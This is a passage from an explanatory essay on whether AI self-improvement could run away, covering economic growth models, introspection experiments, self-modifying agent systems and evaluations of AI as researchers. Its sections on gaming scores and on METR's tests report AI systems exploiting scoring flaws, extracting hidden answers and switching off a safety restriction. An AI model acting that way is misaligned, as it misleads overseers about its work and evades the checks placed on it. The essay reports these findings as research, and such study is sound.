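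Both explanations fit what happened, so we can't use Engelbart's case to choose between them. Engelbart never had a tool that does the hard part of the thinking. Yudkowsky expected such a tool to make a closed loop possible, while Hanson expected its owners to still need thousands of small insights from elsewhere.

### More people, more ideas

A larger effect may have come from having more thinkers. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves. He also assumes that, for most of history, better technology increased population rather than income per person. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so growth accelerates. This corresponds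 to an exponent of 2 in the standard growth equation.

Kremer tested this against estimates of world population. If the simple model were exactly right, the last column, calculated from those estimates, would be the same in every row:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
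| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% | 0.41% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, so the last column varies little by comparison. The fit is much worse over some shorter periods, such as the century of the Black Death, when world population fell.

His second test compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. He ranked them by their technology in about 1500, and the order matched their ranking by land area, from largest to smallest: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, where the last inhabitants had died out. His model predicts this order because larger regions could start with more people. If every order were equally likely, the chance of a match would be 1 in 24 for the four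 inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. A large landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate, so the Old World might have come first even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer's model predicted a population density of 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated 0.36, but it correctly predicted that densities in Australia and Tasmania would barely rise.

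The feedback in this model comes from the number of minds, and it doesn't require anyone to become more intelligent or to understand how a brain works.

### Steps or a smooth curve

Hanson describes the same history as a series of growth modes, each with a steady growth rate. In his preferred model, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, and every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, but it takes over gradually and becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. If another mode followed with a speed-up similar to earlier ones, the economy would double every one to three weeks.

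Two or three past transitions are a very small sample from which to predict another. The model also overestimates recent growth. Its figures imply a doubling time of about 13 years around 2010, but world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) instead fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. He treated the actual history as one of many paths that output could have taken, given random shocks. In his preferred estimate, the growth exponent is 1.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Projected from 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model also implies a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

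Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He does not expect infinite output, but he thinks the economy could speed up greatly, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, but the curve had fitted 2,000 years of estimates. It soon stopped fitting. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked.

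Output growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output that took 1,000 years, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

The data behind the early part of all these curves are weak. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the main long-run series to a few shared sources. Angus Maddison's figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used the same atlas, and the economist Brad De Long combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's later estimates of income. Hanson started from De Long's series. These studies therefore don't independently confirm one another, even where they agree.

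IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains that the doubling time for hunter-gatherers comes from two population figures: about 10,000 early humans two million years ago and 4 million people when farming began. These two figures would not show any long pause or sudden jump in between. The evidence that growth was far slower in prehistory than in 1960 is very strong, but the data can't reliably show whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in steps.

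### Research needs more and more researchers

While growth was levelling off, the number of researchers kept rising. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the percentage growth in a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. The 18-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is an estimate from this paper, and it implies that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. The paper's 2017 version puts the fall at between 8-fold and 352-fold, depending on whose research is counted. The largest figures are based on only one or two companies.

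Other fields show the same pattern as chips. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields didn't grow any faster. In the United States as a whole, research effort has also risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and its productivity has fallen 41-fold. This may be partly because people have more to learn before they can contribute. Inventors are now older when they first patent something, and they work in larger teams.

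Only some of these figures imply that a closed research loop would fade. For chips, research effort doubled about four times while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, which gives a returns parameter r of about 5. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year and research effort by 4.3%, which gives an r of about 0.4. Both estimates are rough, because chipmakers borrow ideas from other fields and income depends on more than research. Still, they differ enough to show that research productivity can fall whether returns are very high or very low.

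Research may not be the main problem. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American companies from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. A company's patents were as closely linked to its growth as ever, but growth from other causes had weakened. Patents cover only some ideas, so this does not refute Bloom and colleagues, but it casts doubt on their assumption that slower growth means fewer ideas. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, argues that a huge number of AI researchers could relieve a shortage of ideas but would help much less if regulation or weak competition is holding growth back.

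A third view is that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, for example from 100 to 102 to 104, rather than exponentially. This corresponds to an exponent of 0 in the standard equation. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds this pattern, with the yearly amount increasing around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, better technology does not normally speed up the next improvement, but a few changes have done so.

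### Brains that nobody could copy

People have been improving their own thinking for 5,000 years, and the result today is steady economic growth. One explanation is that such improvement never causes runaway growth, because each new tool speeds up only some parts of thinking. Another is that growth was heading towards a runaway until the population stopped growing fast enough to sustain it.

The timing favours the explanation that growth stopped accelerating because of a shortage of brains. Growth accelerated while more output led to more people. Once richer parents began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced enough new thinkers, and the acceleration ended within about a decade. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that steady growth since 1880 is what we should expect if ideas get harder to find and output no longer produces enough extra people.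 Countries made up for this by moving more of their population into research, but that can't continue once most of the suitable people already do it. An AI company could restore the link between output and new thinkers by buying more chips and running more copies of its best model on them, whereas a new human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train.

This argument depends on ancient data that may be wrong. It is about the number of minds, and people have never been able to rewrite their brains, so it doesn't support the idea that self-reflection or rewriting a mind would cause runaway growth in intelligence.

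Computers are the best evidence for the view that speeding up some parts of thinking brings limited gains while the other parts stay slow. They made arithmetic, once a large part of scientific work, many millions of times faster and almost free. But American productivity growth picked up for only about a decade from the mid-1990s and then fell back.

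## Experiments on AI systems that examine or modify themselves

Programmers can copy and edit an AI system, which nobody has been able to do with a human brain. Researchers have therefore built and tested small versions of two of the proposed gates, self-reflection and self-modification.

### Correcting an answer without help

The simplest test of self-reflection is to ask a model to criticise its own answer and write a better one. In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues built Self-Refine, which has a model do this repeatedly. Only the answer changes, so nothing carries over to the next task. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, note that Self-Refine's gains level off after a few rounds. In 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, models mostly failed to correct their reasoning mistakes and sometimes made their answers worse. One likely reason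 is that the same weights produce both the answer and the critique, so whatever causes a mistake also tends to make the model approve of it.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an experiment in which models from three companies went through ten rounds of self-criticism on four kinds of task. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restore progress.

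This counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that self-improvement stalls because models lack introspection. The outside check gave the models some information about whether the answer was right, but no new insight into their own workings.

Training can also make self-correction more reliable, so the early failures were not a permanent limit of language models. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several attempts.

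### Detecting an injected concept

A model can talk fluently about its own thinking because its training text is full of people talking about theirs. To check whether the model's account is accurate, researchers need to know what is happening inside it, and the surest way to know is to cause it themselves.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey's main experiment had four steps:

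1. Record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the bread pattern to the activations while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions bread, and then names the concept correctly.

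The order matters in the fourth step because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. When the pattern was too weak, the model usually reported nothing. When it was too strong, the model rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models falsely reported one. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that they did not, at least on unrelated questions where the right answer was no.

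A second experiment tested whether models use such information without being asked to. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as its own when Lindsey had also injected the matching pattern into its earlier activations. The model seems to have checked the word against those activations.

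Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best overall, which fits the idea that introspection grows with intelligence. But among the other models, success at detecting injections had little to do with capability. Models that had finished only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, gave so many false alarms that they showed no net ability to detect an injection. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests did better than the public versions of the same models. Later training therefore matters a great deal and may bring out an ability that is already there.

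Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found stronger evidence of a hidden ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They injected concepts into the model's earlier context, then asked about them. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, and this signal faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document beforehand that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

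The model's answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts it had received, 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 without it. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take about 3.2 bits, so the model was still far from reliable.

The detection rate rose more than a hundredfold between these two conditions, although the weights did not change. If a new and more capable model had produced the same jump, it could easily have looked as if the model had crossed an intelligence threshold. Researchers looking for such a threshold therefore need to vary the prompt and the training as well as the model.

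These tests all require much less self-knowledge than a system would need to improve itself. A report that the concept of bread is active does not help anyone decide which of several billion weights to change. The systems that do modify themselves instead read their own code and the records of their failures, much as a human engineer would.

### STOP: a program that improves programs

Nearly all self-modifying systems repeatedly propose a change, apply it to a copy of themselves, score the copy, and then keep or discard it. Liu and colleagues call whatever carries out these steps the improver. In most systems the improver never changes, but recursive self-improvement requires it to get better too.

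Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one of the first systems of this kind with a language model. Their improver is a short scaffold program. It takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, they could give it its own code to improve:

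Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The score û is the average quality of the programs an improver produces for a set of test problems.

In the main test problem, a hidden rule labels each ten-bit string by whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. Average scores rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%.

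With the original improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the puzzle, against 61% for GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 was weaker at rewriting the improver. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. One proposal replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to a short solution but ruined the improver's longer code.

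This is the most direct evidence so far that successful self-modification can depend on a model's ability. But it comes from only three models, which differed in training as well as in intelligence. GPT-3.5's three successes in 25 runs also suggest that reliability rises gradually rather than at a sharp boundary. Someone who ran the GPT-3.5 loop eight times and kept the best result could expect about one success. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold and a larger budget might make up for a weaker model. How much intelligence a loop needs therefore depends partly on how well it discards bad changes.

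"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)", a 2023 paper, tested whether GPT-4 could improve a scaffold, which is a program that calls the model to improve code, by running the scaffold on itself. GPT-4 succeeded, but no runaway growth in intelligence followed. STOP could rewrite only the scaffold, so GPT-4, which supplied all the ideas, stayed unchanged.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the loop to a full coding agent, a model with tools that can read, write and run code. It too changes only the scaffold. Where the original Gödel machine demanded a proof, this one relies on test scores:

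1. Start an archive with one simple agent.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but no agent's chance is zero unless its score is perfect.
3. Give a second model the record of a task that the parent failed, and have it propose one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
5. Test the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
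6. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a human engineer might try. The agent gained a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and it began making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose the best.

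Zhang, Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent solved 14%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

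The second row is the most informative about recursion. When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, and letting improved agents make them added another 11. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore needed no recursion. Another sign that the improver got better is that 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change.

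Without an archive of old versions (last row), the system made hardly any progress, because one bad change damages the agent that has to make the next one. At two points in the main run, ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Some of the gains carried over to models that the loop had not used. On SWE-bench, the final scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some improvements were therefore general, while others mostly made up for the weaknesses of one model.

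The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. It also assumes that an agent that codes well will improve itself well. Later systems relax these restrictions in different ways:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine.
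- Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it is working on a task.
- Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes.
- The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its graders along with its agents, and checks each new grader against a fixed standard or human labels.

Other systems change only an agent's memory, for example by saving written instructions for later use. On a test called SkillsBench, instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, but those written by models did not measurably help. Chen, Wang and Qu describe several newer methods that try to close this gap by testing and revising the instructions.

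### Reaching the model itself

All these scaffolds are limited because the model inside them doesn't improve. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, came closer to removing that limit. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

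Gemini thus helped to speed up its own training, but the feedback is weak. The two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. If every new generation of Gemini cut the training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. AlphaEvolve also made other savings, including through better scheduling in Google's data centres. Chen, Wang and Qu consider it the clearest example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

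Other systems change a model's weights directly. In A-Evolve-Training, an AI system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. For several weeks, without human help, it proposed changes to the data and training methods, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had chosen the goal and the range of methods the system could try, and it completed only four rounds.

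### Better at improving, or only at the task?

A rising score shows that a system has become better at its task, but not that the improver has become better, because the improver and the thing it works on usually change together. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with two starting programs that have the same score. Any improver would raise the first program's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8, because the second is easier to improve. If an early improver works on the first program and a later one works on the second, the later improver will look eight times as good even though the two are equally good.

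A fair test of whether an AI system has become better at making improvements gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of the same starting system and the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of the 26 reported some relevant comparison, but only four ran the fair test. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the result for the fourth, STOP, was mixed.

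In one of the three, a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised it by 7.2, nearly 50% more. This shows that an improver can itself be improved. Runaway growth would require this to happen round after round without the gains shrinking, which a single comparison can't show.

| System | What it changes | What supplies the score | Evidence of a better improver |
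|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The current answer | The same model | None, since nothing carries over |
| STOP | Scaffold | Automatic scoring of programs | Beat the original improver on five new problems, but mixed results overall |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Coding tests | Beat a version whose improver never changed |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Scaffold and graders | Graders checked against a fixed standard | Beat a version with fixed graders, which doesn't isolate the improver |
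| MetaRSI | Data and training methods | Tests kept separate from development | Won the fair test, 7.2 points to 4.9 |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including training code | Automatic measurements such as speed | None; the gains were in the programs |
| A-Evolve-Training | Weights | Its own tests and a public leaderboard | Revised its own search method once |

The evidence for many of the reported gains is also weaker than it appears. Only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently. A language model did much of the first round of classifying the studies for this audit, and the figure was only 14% in a random sample that people checked.

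Repeated runs matter because a system can appear to improve by luck. Suppose it tries 99 changes that make no difference and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Under simple assumptions about random error, Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that it will keep about four of them and report a gain of 2.5 times the typical error in a score. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a typical error of about 3.5 points. Such luck could explain several of the 30 points that the Darwin Gödel Machine gained on SWE-bench, but not most of them.

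### Why the loops stall

Most of these loops make their largest gains early. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress tapered off quickly when the first agent made all the changes. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a comparison of 34 ways to spend extra computing on a model's answers. The largest gain was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the compute. A scaffold can help a model use the abilities it has, but there is less left to gain once the scaffold does this well.

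The quality of the score sets another limit. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the possible sources from most to least reliable:

1. Proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof.
2. Tests that run the code, which can miss errors.
3. Other models acting as judges, which can share the mistakes of the model they judge.
4. The model's own confidence.

They find that the most successful self-improving systems rely on the first two, though they call this an observed pattern, not a measured law. The reliable methods cover the fewest tasks, and no test can yet determine whether a research question is worth asking.

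### Gaming the score

A self-improvement loop selects the programs that score highest, including those that benefit from mistakes in the scoring. In Zelikman and colleagues' tests of STOP, one program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and was scored at more than 1,000% accuracy. Programs that ignored their budget limits also scored higher, so the loop selected them until the researchers enforced the limits.

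They also measured how often a model would switch off a safety restriction on the code it ran. GPT-4 did so in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate. GPT-4, the stronger model, was better at making improvements but also switched off the restriction more often, so reliable checks may become more important as the model in a self-improvement loop gets better.

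A judge that learns along with the system can fail less obviously. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while their accuracy stayed the same.

The best remedy is to test the final system on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. Researchers can also require stronger statistical evidence before accepting a change. In one set of experiments, such a rule cut the share of false improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero. A-Evolve-Training detected this kind of problem itself. Partway through, its internal scores reached record highs while its external results stayed the same, and it began to count high internal scores as evidence against a change.

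### Training on generated data

Loops that change the weights also risk model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model trains on the output of the one before, rare kinds of content gradually disappear and the output degenerates. Suppose a fact appears in one text in a thousand. A sample of a thousand generated texts has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact or pass it on to the next model. Over many generations this removes the variety that, in Henrich's model of culture, drives improvement.

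The usual remedy is to keep adding outside information. Developers mix in human-written text, or have a computer check generated answers and keep only the correct ones. In self-play, for example, one copy of a model sets programming problems and another solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the solutions. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that loops with no outside information do degrade, but that no practical system has to work that way. Nobody knows how much outside information is needed.

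Training can fail even when the scores are correct. In one study of models learning to write code, a computer checked every answer, yet the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. In self-play, the copy that sets the problems can also settle on a narrow range, which leaves the other copy with little to learn.

### How many loops run without people

Chen, Wang and Qu sorted their 1,250 papers, all from 2024 to 2026, by what the AI improves and by who checks the result. In nearly all the papers, an automatic score guides the changes and people check the outcome. In the rest, either a person reviews every change or the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. These fully closed loops are "sparse everywhere", and rarest among systems that carry out AI research. Chen, Wang and Qu think the most consequential closed loops are those in which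 a system also rewrites its own standard of success.

The survey covers only a sample of papers, which one person sorted largely by keywords in their titles and abstracts. It also excludes unpublished work. The leading AI companies, which have the strongest models and the most compute, could be running closed loops they have not described in any paper.

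## Tests of AI systems as AI researchers

Systems that rewrite their own scaffold leave the model inside it unchanged. Building a better model requires the work of an AI research team: writing the code, choosing and interpreting experiments, and deciding which questions are worth the compute. Evaluators can give an AI system each part of this work and compare its performance with people's, so successor design is easier to test than the other proposed gates.

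### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to all the results, which has the form

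P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

- P is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the time horizon.
- s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is eight hours and s is 1, the model completes 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. The time horizon measures difficulty, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

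Failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would not help with the tasks it always fails, and in Tadepalli's model such tasks set the limit on research.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

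Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer ones, but people have only estimated how long some of these take. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

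| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR's original tasks also came with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most research lacks. Work can pass an automatic test without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a study of code changes by AI agents that passed the tests in a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

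### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight new AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tested model describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

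Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

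Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months throughout. Both results can be true because the last hours of an attempt usually bring small gains. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that scores 5% higher at every stage would match the expert's final score in about half the time. Halving the time matters to a feedback loop because it has the same effect as a chip that runs twice as fast. But this measures how quickly a model matches an expert's final score, and a model could do that much sooner without going on to score much higher.

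The tasks supplied a question and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The second figure also probably understates how the model compares, because the experts could see their scores. The separate coding agent seems to matter less. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

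The best experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. It also rarely abandoned an idea partway through, a weakness like the one in the experiment that Salvaggio cited. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. The limit of forty hours on one chip may favor combining known methods.

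To improve itself, a system has to predict what a change will do, and Jaffe and Sherburn also tested this ability. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier ones, and asked them to predict the next score. On their scale, repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. Better predictions would let an AI skip experiments with obvious outcomes, which would ease the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe. More thinking may also help. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the range of uncertainty included no gain.

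People may still have the advantage on larger projects. METR (2026) proposed measuring an AI's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become the more cost-effective researchers. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The news site The Decoder reports that the best expenditure horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort in the whole contest. People had to spend very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement, so the AI agents were more cost-effective only up to about the cost of one such improvement. METR did not test the newest models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

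### Agents that retrain other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents more of the research process. The agents read the literature, invented training methods, wrote the code and tested the results. They tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small models without making the models less capable. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to two days and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training time on one chip.

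The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers had only one try, however, while the reported agent method was the best of about 150, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The researchers might have fixed this if they had seen the results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. The experiment is better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour.

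Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. The agents seemed to benefit from one another. In a single trial on reducing flattery, they achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they could not. This resembles the advantage of larger groups of learners in Henrich's model, but the agents' methods varied little. About 98% of their methods against flattery used the same basic approach, which was already common in the literature.

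### Work without an automatic score

In all these tests, someone had already chosen the problems, and a computer could usually measure progress. Models do worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. For one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

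In shadow evaluations, researchers give agents the question behind an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the answer. The agents can't look up the result, and the graders know the subject well. Agents have done worse on these evaluations than on tasks with automatic scores, even though people have already done the hard work of choosing a question worth asking.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The right answer was the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, with 60% on 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

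These scores provide little evidence that any model has this ability. A score of 60% means getting about 55 of the 92 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If 20 models guessed independently, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one did that well. The scores also don't show that Fable 5 judges proposals better than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because 92 pairs are too few to reliably distinguish 50% from 60%.

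TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, whose judgement may be wrong. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this figure by keeping only confident judgements made after discussion and pairs with clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model could therefore do badly on TASTE and still be good at choosing experiments, or do well on it and be bad at choosing them.

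Models may do better on work with a clear score than on choosing research questions because, as Salvaggio noted, developers can automate feedback on the first but perhaps not on the second. If so, the gap would reflect how developers train models more than how intelligent the models are, and a more capable model might not close it without a new source of feedback.

People might also fail to notice the mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

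### A smooth rise or a jump

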